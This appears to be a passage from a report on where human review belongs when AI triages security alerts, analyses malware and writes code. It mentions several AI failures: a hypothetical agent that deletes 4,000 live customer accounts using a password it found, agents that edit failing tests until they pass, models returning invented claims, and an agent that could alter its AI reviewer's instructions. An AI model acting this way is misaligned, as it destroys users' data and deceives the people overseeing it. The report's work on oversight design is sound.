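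That limit may be reasonable for incomplete notes, but not for missed attacks. If four of the 20 sampled alerts were missed attacks, the SOC would be missing about 100 a day and could still pass. A single missed attack in the sample should therefore trigger an investigation. Even then, if the SOC wrongly closed one of its 500 alerts each day, a daily sample of 20 would have a 29% chance of including none of those errors in a month.

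Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* calls wrongly closed alerts the most dangerous quality failure. It also recommends tracking alerts that an analyst closed but that later proved to be part of an incident. This takes little effort because the incident has already revealed the mistake, but it can't replace random sampling.

In the table, extra sampling of unusual cases finds more than three times as many mistakes as random sampling because these cases are a tenth of the closures but contain half of the mistakes. If unusual cases were no more likely to contain mistakes than others, both methods would find the same number. There seems to be no published trial of extra sampling in a SOC, but Tsegai and colleagues' results suggest some signs that a closure is doubtful.

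An empty search is one sign that a person should check the AI's decision to close an alert. When its searches found no records, one version of the AI dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. It apparently treated the absence of results as evidence that nothing was wrong. Across the five versions, closures after entirely empty searches made up about a fifth of all closures and about a third of the wrong ones. Checking these first would catch more mistakes than checking the same number at random, but a SOC that checked only these would miss most of the mistakes.

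Disagreement between different AI investigations may be a better signal. The best single version escalated 134 of the 225 attack alerts, while the five versions together escalated 199. Analysts who reviewed every alert that any version escalated would have read 342 alerts, or 27% of the total, and would not have seen 26 of the attack alerts. Running five investigations of every alert costs more than running one, and a SOC would need to test how many of the five it could drop.

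Asking the AI to reconsider its own answer is no substitute for human review. One self-checking version corrected 16 mistakes but made 79 correct answers wrong. Another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first version, the AI made 74 of its 95 changes without new evidence, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read.

A SOC can add signals based on its own risks, such as the first closure of a new type of alert or any closure involving an administrator's account. It should also preserve the AI's original verdict. University analysts deleted the assistant's expression of uncertainty from 26 of the 108 reports before filing them. An auditor who saw only the final tickets could not have picked out those cases for a closer look.

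The SOC can also require better evidence before the AI closes an alert. In the redesigned system, the AI needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete investigation. A record showing that the clerk's phone had connected through the company's Singapore network would be positive evidence, so the AI could close the alert about her login on its own. If it had only found no signs of compromise, it could ask for approval.

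A stricter standard sends more alerts to people. The redesigned system escalated 18.4% of alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the others, but about 95% of those it escalated were real attacks. In a real SOC, more of the escalated alerts would be false alarms, because attacks make up a much smaller share of all alerts. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed would accept that, since they thought language models should lean towards false positives.

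Whether every remaining closure needs approval depends on the AI's miss rate and on how common attacks are. If 1% of a SOC's alerts are real attacks, an AI that misses 3.1% of them would be wrong in about one closure in 3,200, and an AI that misses 40.4% would be wrong in about one in 250. Under the costs assumed earlier, a check is worthwhile if more than one closure in 700 hides an attack, so only the first AI could close alerts without approval.

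### Containment by asset and account

An ordinary office laptop is the simplest case. Under the cost rule, the AI can isolate it without approval, as long as the SOC limits how many laptops the AI can isolate per hour.

The clerk's account is similar, although analysts disagree about locking accounts automatically. One told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is riskier than locking the wrong account, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another considered automated responses too risky. The first analyst's argument is stronger if unlocking takes minutes, because a clerk who has to wait until the next day may miss the payroll deadline. A company that automates locking should therefore have someone on duty who can confirm a person's identity and restore access.

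Both mistakes do more harm when the account belongs to an executive. A false alarm may lock the finance director out in the middle of a negotiation, while an intruder may read confidential plans or order a payment. The SOC can respond in two steps. The AI first ends every open session, so whoever is using the account has to sign in again, which inconveniences the real executive for a minute or so. An analyst then calls her on a known number before deciding whether to disable the account. An intruder who has both her password and her second authentication factor can sign back in, so the analyst has to call quickly.

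A domain controller is a server that checks passwords and permissions across a Windows network. If the AI isolates one by mistake, employees may be unable to sign in and business software may stop working. But an intruder who controls it can create accounts and gain access to almost anything on the network, so waiting until morning for approval would be dangerous. The SOC needs someone on call who can decide within minutes. Until that person decides, the SOC could let the AI take a narrower step, such as blocking the server's connection to one suspicious outside address.

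The person on call also has to judge whether isolation would work. Companies often run several domain controllers that share the same accounts, so an intruder with a stolen administrator's password could move to another one. The company would then have disrupted its own staff for little benefit.

Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps and furnaces. Isolating a controller may leave operators unable to see or adjust a process that is still running, and someone could be injured. Because an injury can't be undone, the AI should not isolate these systems on its own. Someone responsible for the plant has to agree as well as the SOC analyst, because the analyst may know that the controller is behaving suspiciously but not whether it is safe to disconnect. Engineers can test in advance whether the plant can run without its link to the office network. If it can, the AI could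 recommend cutting that link, which is safer than isolating the controller.

These distinctions depend on the AI correctly identifying the asset it would isolate. On 12 of the 108 university tickets, analysts had to add details such as the device or its user by hand because the assistant's tools had found nothing. A rule that permits automatic isolation of "ordinary laptops" should therefore require approval for any machine that the AI can't identify. Otherwise, the AI could treat a domain controller missing from the inventory like a laptop.

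### Changes to detection rules

Isolating a computer by mistake affects only that computer, but a mistaken detection rule can affect every computer that receives it. A rule that is too broad may block legitimate programs or overwhelm analysts with alerts, while one that is too narrow may miss attacks without raising an alert, so people who audit closed alerts won't see them either.

AI makes detection rules quicker to write, but the rules may be wrong. A security engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a language model lacked knowledge of the products involved and mixed things up. Another interviewee's SOC releases a response playbook only after at least two people have approved it. The same requirement suits detection rules, but reviewers can't spot every fault by reading a rule, so a SOC also has to control how rules are released.

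A failure in 2024, which did not involve AI, shows why. CrowdStrike's endpoint security software relies on a program, called a sensor, on each protected computer. According to the company's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024), it released an update for its Windows sensors at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The update was meant to gather data about possible new attack techniques, but it crashed Windows.

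CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor itself in stages. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* explains that these versions went through automated tests, internal use and release to early adopters before reaching all customers. Customers could also choose which of their machines received the latest version. The rapid updates to detection content skipped those stages. A program called the Content Validator checked them, but a bug in the validator let the faulty update through. Three earlier pieces of detection content, released up to April, had worked as expected and gave no sign of a problem.

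The damage took time to repair. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

CrowdStrike changed its tests and its release process. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists upgraded tests, extra deployment layers and additional acceptance checks, all complete by early August. Under the staged release plan described in Intelligent Tech Channels' *Issue 78*, updates would go first to a small "canary" group of computers and then to progressively larger groups, while CrowdStrike monitored sensor and computer performance. Customers also gained control over where and when they received the rapid updates, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

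A person who approved the update in advance would have had to find a fault that the validator missed. A staged release can limit the damage even if no one understands the fault. If a company with 10,000 computers sends a new rule to 100 of them first and those 100 crash, it can stop the release before the other 9,900 are affected.

Staging delays protection against new attacks. One compromise is a faster rollout for rules that only raise alerts than for rules that block programs. This is reasonable for rules that run on a central SIEM but less safe for software on each computer, since CrowdStrike's update was meant only to collect data and still caused crashes. For an urgent rule, each stage could last minutes instead of days.

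A staged release catches crashes and floods of alerts, but not a rule that has become too narrow. If someone changes a rule to ignore all logins from Singapore, the canary computers will run normally and analysts will receive fewer alerts, which looks like an improvement. The SOC should test such a change by replaying logs from known attacks and counting the alerts that would disappear. Peters and Hencinski give the example of an automated warning that a proposed change would drop 250,000 other alerts. Giving the exception an expiry date also forces someone to reconsider it.

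Changes to the AI's instructions need the same treatment. If an analyst responds to the clerk's alert by telling the AI that logins from Singapore are harmless, the AI may close the next alert about a real intruder logging in from there. A safer instruction would name the company network's addresses and apply only to company-managed devices.

At the university, analysts could write their own instructions for the assistant, including the order of its searches and when to drop a line of inquiry. They used these on 55 of the 108 tickets. On those tickets, the typical final report reused 98% of the assistant's draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. This suggests that analysts liked the results better, but the researchers didn't measure whether the investigations were more accurate. Instructions that make the AI give up too early could also produce a tidy report. The SOC should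 test new instructions on old tickets with known answers, including some real attacks, before anyone uses them on live alerts.

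## Review in malware analysis

When an AI wrongly closes an alert, the mistake usually concerns one event, but security software can apply a wrong verdict on a file to every computer that holds the same file. The AI's report on a file also mixes facts that a reviewer can look up in minutes with guesses that she may never be able to confirm.

In a hypothetical case, an unfamiliar program turns up on 300 of a company's computers. It takes screenshots and sends them to an outside server. It could be spyware, or a support tool that the help desk installed without telling the security team.

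### From an unknown file to a named threat

Malware analysis starts with a quick sort, in which an analyst or an AI clears the file, flags it as malicious or passes it on for closer study. Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIAGE-CPG* that wrongly clearing a malicious file is hard to correct because the file, like a closed alert, leaves the queue.

The analyst next does a static inspection, which means examining the file without running it. She looks at the text inside the file, its digital signature and the Windows functions it uses, and might find a screen-capture function and the server's address. But malware authors often compress or encrypt their code so that it unpacks only when the program runs, which hides most of these clues.

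Running the file in a sandbox can expose what the packing hid. The sandbox records which files the program changes and which servers it contacts, but only while the program is being observed. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) describes a system that can observe each program for 60 seconds. A program that waited ten minutes before taking its first screenshot would look harmless. AI agents may be less help at this step than at the others. The survey *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) covers agents that only read files and agents that also run them, but found none that specialises in running them.

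The analyst uses a decompiler to learn what else the program could do. It turns machine code back into something like source code, usually without the programmer's original names. The result is often too long to read in full. Sava and colleagues collected 1,000 Windows programs, in which the median program had about 300 functions (the blocks of code that make up a program) and the largest had 49,519. Their system had the AI read about 40 functions per program.

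The analyst or the AI then describes what the program does and decides whether it is malicious. If it is, someone writes a detection rule for it. Some investigators also identify the malware's family (a group of programs that share code) or its probable authors. Most companies can skip that step because they can block a program without knowing who wrote it.

### Findings and inferences

An AI may put all of this into one fluent report, in which a network address and an accusation seem equally reliable. A reviewer needs to separate what she can check against the file from what the AI has inferred.

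| Statement in the report | Kind | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The function at this address captures the screen | Finding | Open that address in the decompiler |
| The program contacted this server | Finding | Read the sandbox's network record |
| The program can delete files | Inference from code | Find the code and see whether anything would trigger it |
| The program does not record passwords | Inference from a search | Look at the parts of the program that the AI did not read |
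| The program is spyware | Inference about intent | Find out who installed it and why |
| A particular criminal group wrote it | Inference about authorship | Compare it with evidence from outside the file |

A reviewer can draw a wrong inference from a correct finding. The screen-capture code is in the program whether the help desk or a criminal installed it. The reviewer may never learn which by reading more code, but might by calling the help desk.

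Choi similarly instructs the AI to distinguish what a program can do from what it did, since networking functions suggest that a program can communicate but don't show that it has. Sava and colleagues tell their models to consider harmless explanations for suspicious code, and warn them that a failed search does not prove that a capability is absent. The AI in Tsegai and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when it dismissed attack alerts after its searches found nothing.

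*LCC-LLM* (2026) argues that general-purpose language models can make unsupported claims about malware because their answers are often not based on the code or on verified intelligence. A second AI can remove some of these claims. *Malaika* (2026) describes a system in which an AI reviewer checks the draft report before release. When the researchers removed this reviewer, the system correctly identified slightly more of the attackers' techniques but also reported more techniques that were not there.

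Another approach is to have the AI list its claims and use a fixed formula to turn them into a verdict, so that people can see what each claim contributed. Choi compared this with asking the AI directly for a verdict, using six models and 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. The direct verdict was more accurate with every model, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The list still has some value because a team can inspect it and recalculate the verdict under a new formula without running the model again. A team could request the list along with the direct verdict, but the listed claims might not be the reasons for that verdict. Experts also did not check whether the claims in Choi's study were true.

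Attackers may also write files to mislead the model that analyses them, so a reviewer should not treat the model's output as neutral evidence.

### People who reverse-engineer with an AI's help

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from the finished file, and a reviewer has to do some of it to check an AI's report. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed experiment on how AI affects this work. In it, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two small programs, one with a language model's help and one without. The program that came with help was chosen at random. The researchers scored how much each person understood and divided the score by the time taken.

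Novices understood the programs nearly twice as fast with the model, which brought them level with the experts. Experts gained almost nothing. The model helped experts recognise standard algorithms quickly, but they spent longer on some of the custom code, where they presumably needed more help.

Novices' performance varied widely around their average. Among people working with the model, five of the ten best performers were novices, but so were nine of the ten worst. A manager therefore can't assume that any novice with a good model can replace an expert reviewer. The study measured how well people understood a program, which is different from how well they catch errors in a finished report.

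False leads were rare but time-consuming. Three people reported a buffer overflow, a common programming flaw, in a function that had none. The model had suggested it to all three, and each spent more than three times the average time on that function. People who more often asked the model to look for flaws also tended to understand less, although people who were already confused may have asked more often. Overall, misunderstandings were equally common with and without the model's help, appearing in ten of 48 write-ups in each case.

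People who named more of the program's functions and variables themselves understood it better, but names from the model were not linked to better understanding. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a theory of what the code does. If they are right, a reviewer who receives code the AI has already labelled may overestimate how well she understands it. She could name a few important functions herself before looking at the AI's names.

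The participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine AI models working alone, including much newer ones, and ran each model five times on each program. The human figures are for the ten people with the highest understanding per minute on each program.

| | Score on first program (of 7) | Score on second program (of 7) |
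|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three strongest models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the first program and 47 on the second. A reviewer who repeats the whole analysis at human speed loses most of the time the AI saved. It makes more sense to check the findings on which the verdict depends.

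Results from the weaker models show why the analyst should still check something. Seventeen of the 90 runs scored zero. In 12 of those, the AI made no more than two useful requests to its analysis tools, yet it returned a full report with invented claims. A reviewer would have seen this in the tool log within seconds. A team could also have software reject any report for which the AI opened almost none of the code, before a person spends time on it.

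Neither program was malware, and both were small, with 26 functions each and no deliberate attempt to hide what the code did. The first experiment's researchers had published both programs, so some newer models may have been trained on them. The scores also count correct findings without deducting points for false ones, so a model could match the best people's scores and still give a reviewer more false leads than they would.

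### Project Ire

Microsoft has tested Project Ire, a prototype AI agent, on actual malware. The agent reverse-engineers a file without any clues about its origin and then classifies it as malicious or benign. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) reports two tests. The first used public Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. The second used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify and were waiting for human experts to review.

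Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the AI flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Microsoft does not state how many files in each test were malicious, but the other figures imply it.

| | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 89% |
| Recall | 83% | 26% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 4% |
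| Share of files that were malicious (calculated) | About 54% | About 55% |

Microsoft emphasises Ire's low false-alarm rate on the hard files, but Ire also missed about three-quarters of the malware among them. The figures imply that roughly half of the files it did not flag were malicious, so a "benign" verdict on a hard file is very weak evidence that it is safe. It would be sensible here to act on the files Ire flags and leave the rest in the experts' queue.

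For each file, Ire builds what Microsoft calls a "chain of evidence", a record of the functions it examined and what it concluded about them. It can also use a validator, a tool that compares claims in Ire's report with this record and with statements from human experts. In one example, Ire correctly found the code that shuts down antivirus programs and named the functions responsible, but it took another function for a defence against analysis. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and the report includes a note that Ire could not confirm it.

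Ire's chain of evidence lets a reviewer open the named functions and check whether they do what the report claims. It is less useful for checking a benign verdict, because it can't show what was in the parts Ire skipped. Microsoft has not reported whether the chain of evidence helps people catch more of Ire's mistakes.

The verdict also depends on how malware is defined. According to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, the agent applies Microsoft's public criteria. A company with stricter rules might want to block a program that Microsoft considers acceptable, even when Microsoft's experts agree with the agent's verdict.

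For at least one malware sample, from a sophisticated attack group, Ire wrote a case that Microsoft considered strong enough to justify automatic blocking, and Defender now blocks the sample. Microsoft does not say whether a person approved the block. In 2025 the company planned to use the prototype within its Defender organisation under the name Binary Analyzer. A year later, Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still used the future tense: "will ship as Binary Analyzer".

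### Why precision falls when malware is rare

Just over half of the files in each of Ire's tests were malicious. The share is probably far smaller among all the files that a company's employees download, so a "malicious" verdict on one of those files would be less likely to be correct, even if Ire's error rates stayed the same.

Suppose an AI has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and it examines 10,000 files.

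| | Half the files are malicious | 1% of the files are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless files flagged | 100 | 198 |
| Precision | 98% | 31% |
| Malicious files cleared | 500 | 10 |
| Share of cleared files that are malicious | One in 11 | One in 971 |

The AI is equally good in both columns. Precision falls because there are now 9,900 harmless files it could wrongly flag and only 100 malicious ones to find. To reach 98% precision when 1% of files are malicious, the AI would have to flag only about one harmless file in 5,400, instead of one in 50. Ire's precision on drivers would fall from 98% to about 30% if 1% of the drivers were malicious and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

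Human review therefore belongs at different points for different streams of files. When malware is rare, a person should approve blocking, because the AI would otherwise block about two harmless files for every malicious one. That person would check 288 flagged files out of 10,000. Cleared files need only an audit, because one in 971 is malicious, which is below the rate of one in 700 at which checking every closure was worthwhile under the costs assumed earlier.

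Half the files might be malicious if other tools have already found them suspicious. The larger problem is then missed malware, which would make up one in 11 of the files the AI clears. The AI could quarantine flagged files on individual computers without approval, but a person, or at least a slower and more thorough analysis, should examine the cleared files before they leave the queue.

A team has to do this calculation with its own AI's error rates, because error rates vary widely. The best of the eight models that Sava and colleagues tested cleared 94% of harmless programs but also 23% of malicious ones. If 1% of files were malicious, about one in 400 of the files it cleared would be malware, and checking every cleared file would be worthwhile under the same assumed costs. The real proportion could be higher, because the researchers left out programs on which antivirus engines disagreed,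 which are probably harder to classify.

Changing the model can also shift the errors between missed malware and false alarms. Some of the eight models cleared most harmless programs and sent few files to analysts, while others caught more malware but sent analysts many more harmless files. A company that replaces its model should recalculate where it needs the review gate, even if the new model has a better overall score.

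### Blocking, rules and attribution

When an AI flags an unfamiliar program as malware at a company with 300 computers, quarantining it on one computer is easy to reverse. An analyst should approve blocking it on all 300, because the block could leave the help desk unable to support anyone if it relies on that program. Besides the AI's main findings, the analyst should check details that aren't in the file, such as who installed the program and when. If the program is already encrypting documents, waiting would be more dangerous than a mistaken block, so the AI could block it on every computer for an hour while the analyst decides whether to keep the block.

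Microsoft appears to accept a similar principle for its newer security agents. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils First Specialized AI Security Model For Cyber Defense* reports that Microsoft says a person must sign off on high-impact actions in a product called Project Perception. Whether a company-wide block counts as high-impact would depend on the product's definition of the term.

A detection rule needs its own review gate even if a person has already confirmed the verdict, because the rule will also apply to files that nobody has examined. If the AI writes a rule that looks for the screen-capture function, the rule would find the spyware but might also block every video-call program. If the rule looks only for the server's address, the attacker can evade it by changing servers. The reviewer should ask what else would match the rule and how easily the attacker could avoid it.

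The team can use software to answer part of the first question by running the rule on files known to be harmless. If about 16,000 such files produce no false alarms, the false alarm rate is probably below one in 5,400, by the rule of thumb given earlier. The files should include the company's own programs, which a public collection would lack. The team should then release the rule in stages, as with other detection rules.

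A human reviewer should approve any attribution before it is published. Shared code can show that two programs are related, but it doesn't prove that the same people wrote both, because criminals copy, buy and steal code from one another. A false accusation may harm an innocent person or cause a diplomatic dispute, and a correction may not undo the harm. Waiting usually does little harm, because defenders can block the program in the meantime. The reviewer should have evidence from outside the malware file, and the published text should distinguish findings from inferences.

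An analyst's private working note needs much less review. If the AI writes "possibly spyware, check the screen-capture function", nothing happens until the analyst checks it, and a mistake usually wastes some of her time. It can waste a good deal, as the imaginary buffer overflow did, so she should test the AI's suggestion against the code before building on it. Requiring a second person to approve every note would slow her down and prevent little harm.

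The AI's note needs review once the analyst copies it into a rule, a customer's report or a request to block the file. By then she may have forgotten that "possibly spyware" was the AI's guess, and a colleague who sees only the finished report has no way of knowing. If the AI labels each statement in the note as a finding or an inference, and the analyst keeps the labels when she copies it, the reviewer can tell which statements still need checking.

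## Review in code pipelines

An AI-written code change goes through more stages than a verdict on a file, and people or programs can check it at each one. The obvious place for a person to approve the change is just before it is merged into the main code, but by then the agent may have carried out a wrong plan or done harm that doesn't appear in the code.

### One change from plan to deployment

Suppose a scanner finds that an online shop's password-reset links never expire, so anyone who gets into a customer's old email could take over the account. A developer asks an AI coding agent to make the links expire after an hour. The agent finds a setting that controls how long temporary credentials last and plans to reduce it to one hour. It doesn't notice that the shop's mobile app uses the same setting, so the change would also log customers out of the app every hour.

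While testing its work, the agent finds a database password in a configuration file. It connects to the live customer database, mistaking it for a test copy, and deletes 4,000 accounts.

| Point | What a check there can catch | What it would find in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A wrong goal or approach, before any code exists | The shared setting |
| Tool permissions | Access that the task doesn't need | The route to the live database |
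| Commit (a saved step in the change) | Passwords and keys in the code | Nothing, unless the agent saved the password |
| Pull request | Faulty logic or missing checks in the changed lines | The shared setting, if the reviewer looks beyond the changed line |
| Automated tests | Behaviour that someone has written a test for | The app logouts, if a test covers them |
| Merge | Missing approvals and clashes with other recent changes | Nothing |
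| Build | Altered dependencies or build scripts | Nothing |
| Deployment | Faults that show up in use | The app logouts, within an hour or two |

At the merge, the reviewer sees one changed line that matches its description, and she will probably approve it. She would have to check what else uses the setting to discover the problem with the app, and the pull request doesn't show that. If the agent had presented its plan first, a colleague who knew the app could have objected in a minute, before the agent did any work.

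The reviewer cannot see that the agent deleted the accounts, because a pull request contains only changes to files. Rejecting the pull request would not restore them. Only an earlier control, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent deletes anything, could have prevented the deletion. Since people approve such requests too readily when there are many of them, it would be safer not to give the agent access to the live password.

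Something similar may have happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. eWeek's *Amazon's AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* describes a 13-hour outage in December after Kiro, an AI coding tool, deleted and recreated an entire environment. According to GeekWire, AWS disputed the Financial Times report that blamed its AI tools for outages.

An agent that writes code may edit a failing automated test until it passes, so a reviewer should read changes to tests as carefully as changes to the program.

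Running the tests can also do harm. GitHub, a code-hosting platform, runs tests and builds through automated workflows that may have access to passwords or other secrets. It treats its own coding agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor, so by default these workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators remove this approval requirement. The agent then gets test results sooner, but code that nobody has read may run with access to the company's secrets.

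A staged release, like those described for detection rules, would reveal the mistake with the app. If the shop applied the change to 1% of its customers, it would see a jump in logins after an hour. A staged release is much less likely to reveal a security flaw, because the software keeps working until an attacker finds the flaw.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. A company applies it to payments when one employee enters an invoice and another approves it. In software, it usually means that the author of a change can't be its only approver.

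Coding agents create a gap in that rule. The developer gives the instructions, but the agent may be recorded as the author, so a rule about authors would let her approve the work she ordered. If she misunderstood the problem when she wrote the instructions, she will probably still misunderstand it when she reviews the result. A dishonest developer could also have the agent write a back door and then approve it herself.

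GitHub's rules for Copilot close this gap only in repositories that require approvals. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the approval of the person who requested the work doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve the pull request before it can merge. A company that uses a different agent should check whether its platform identifies who gave the instructions, especially if the agent works through a shared account.

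GitHub administrators can let Copilot's review count as one of the required approvals for a pull request (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. If someone adds code after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

The announcement does not cover changes that Copilot wrote. A company that requires only one approval should test whether Copilot's approval counts for those changes before it turns the feature on. If it does, a developer could instruct the agent and merge its work without another person seeing it. Requiring approval from at least one person other than that developer would prevent this.

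### Twice as many pull requests

Separation of duties also depends on the second person having time to read the change. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

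| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row shows a 2.09-fold increase among the 564 developers with at least three active months, though AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers' main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase, which they got by comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, so other companies may see smaller increases.

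The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times in number, but its reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The percentages in the table understate the loss of oversight because they don't account for the growth in volume. If the share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew 3.1 times, the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

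Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment. These approvals roughly doubled, while the typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month. Some of the approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the record doesn't show which.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, but it means that the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, declined slightly. After an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since people would have had to undo more changes if much more of the code had been broken.

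Merge and revert rates are poor evidence about security. The merge rate partly measures how strict the reviewers are, and review at this company had changed. Changes are reverted only when someone notices a problem, and a payment page with a missing permission check can work normally for years. The total number of flaws can also rise even if the rate stays flat, since twice as many changes with the same share of security flaws bring twice as many flaws. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

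Many AI-written changes in other projects also get little visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though someone may have read them without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations with AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it, and a manager could start by identifying them.

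### How often reviewers find security flaws

A person who reads the change may still miss the flaw. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 participants reviewed code with two planted vulnerabilities. Only 37% found one and 53% found the other. Participants asked to look for security problems did significantly better. Some of the others may have stopped after finding one flaw, assuming it was the only one.

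Lack of knowledge only partly explains why developers miss vulnerabilities in code review. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a common, easily detected vulnerability, but many could identify it when told that the change contained one. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) used a design that can distinguish lack of knowledge from lack of attention. Participants reviewed a change, learned that the study was about security, and could then look again. Someone who finds the flaw only on the second attempt knew enough to recognise it but hadn't been looking for it.

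A team can include a security question with each review, such as whether someone could reach this page without logging in, even though it can't tell reviewers that a particular change contains a flaw. Asking adds little work and may matter more with AI-written code, because the reviewer can't rely on the model to explain what it meant. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that a human colleague can answer questions about a change, while a language model may invent its account of its own reasoning.

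AI reviewers have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on 1,000 past pull requests from public projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The AI saw the code as it stood at the time and wrote a ranked list of problems, without being told that a bug existed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug in its top five comments for 71.9% of the pull requests, at about $3 per pull request. A model released five months earlier did so for 47.7%.

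The results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 pull requests from two large private repositories. Bugs there were visible in the changed lines in 23% of cases, compared with 46% in the public projects, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Another possible reason is that the models had seen some of the public projects in training. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and they ran their main tests with Copilot's software.

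Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and the best AI together would catch 82.1%. Reviewers had found half of the bugs in the collection before the merge and missed the other half, so the 50% reflects how the researchers built the test and isn't a measured catch rate. Both figures also leave out bugs that nobody ever found.

In the test, people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI was better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. The AI did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. The test covered all kinds of bugs, so it doesn't measure the catch rate for security flaws.

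The test also doesn't count false alarms. It checks only whether one of a model's comments matches the known bug, and the best model wrote about six comments per pull request. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judged correct code to be faulty, and that more elaborate instructions could make this worse. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The experts found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

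*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) applies a stricter test by checking whether the program is more correct after the review than before. It counts the faults a reviewer introduces as well as those it repairs. An AI reviewer that leads developers to "fix" working code can do more harm than its comments suggest, so a company could run the same test on its own past changes.

### Whether an AI reviewer is independent

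If an AI reviewer assumes, as the AI author did, that the shop's reset setting affects nothing else, the review will confirm the error.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares a reviewer that continues the author's conversation with one that starts afresh and one that runs on a different model. Two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings. If each review listed ten problems, about seven would appear in both, so a second review by the same model still finds some new problems. Measuring how much both reviews miss would require planting known flaws.

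An AI reviewer that starts with a fresh context can still pick up the author's mistakes from the pull request. Yang and colleagues found cases where AI reviewers relied on misleading descriptions or code comments. When an agent writes both the code and the description, an error in its reasoning can appear in the description and mislead the reviewer. A team could give the AI reviewer the original request and the code but not the agent's description, much as Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated check.

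Adding more AI reviewers may not be the best use of money. In Yang and colleagues' tests, using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while instructing a single agent to explore more of the code improved it by up to 5.8% at about 10% more cost. Many of the code changes tested were written before coding agents existed, since the collection goes back to 2015, so the tests can't show whether a model misses the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself.

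Independence also depends on who controls the reviewer. If the developer can edit the AI reviewer's instructions, she can tell it to ignore a folder. An agent could make the same edit within the change under review. The company should keep the instructions where neither the developer nor the agent can edit them, and require a person to approve any change to them.

### Sending risky changes to specialists

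*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* criticizes developers for spreading review effort without regard to risk. In risk-tiered review, the company decides in advance which kinds of change need a specialist and which need only a quick look.

| Change | Reviewer | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Login and permissions | Application security engineer | Can someone see or do something they shouldn't? |
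| Payments | Payments engineer, with security if access changes | Can a customer change the price or pay twice? |
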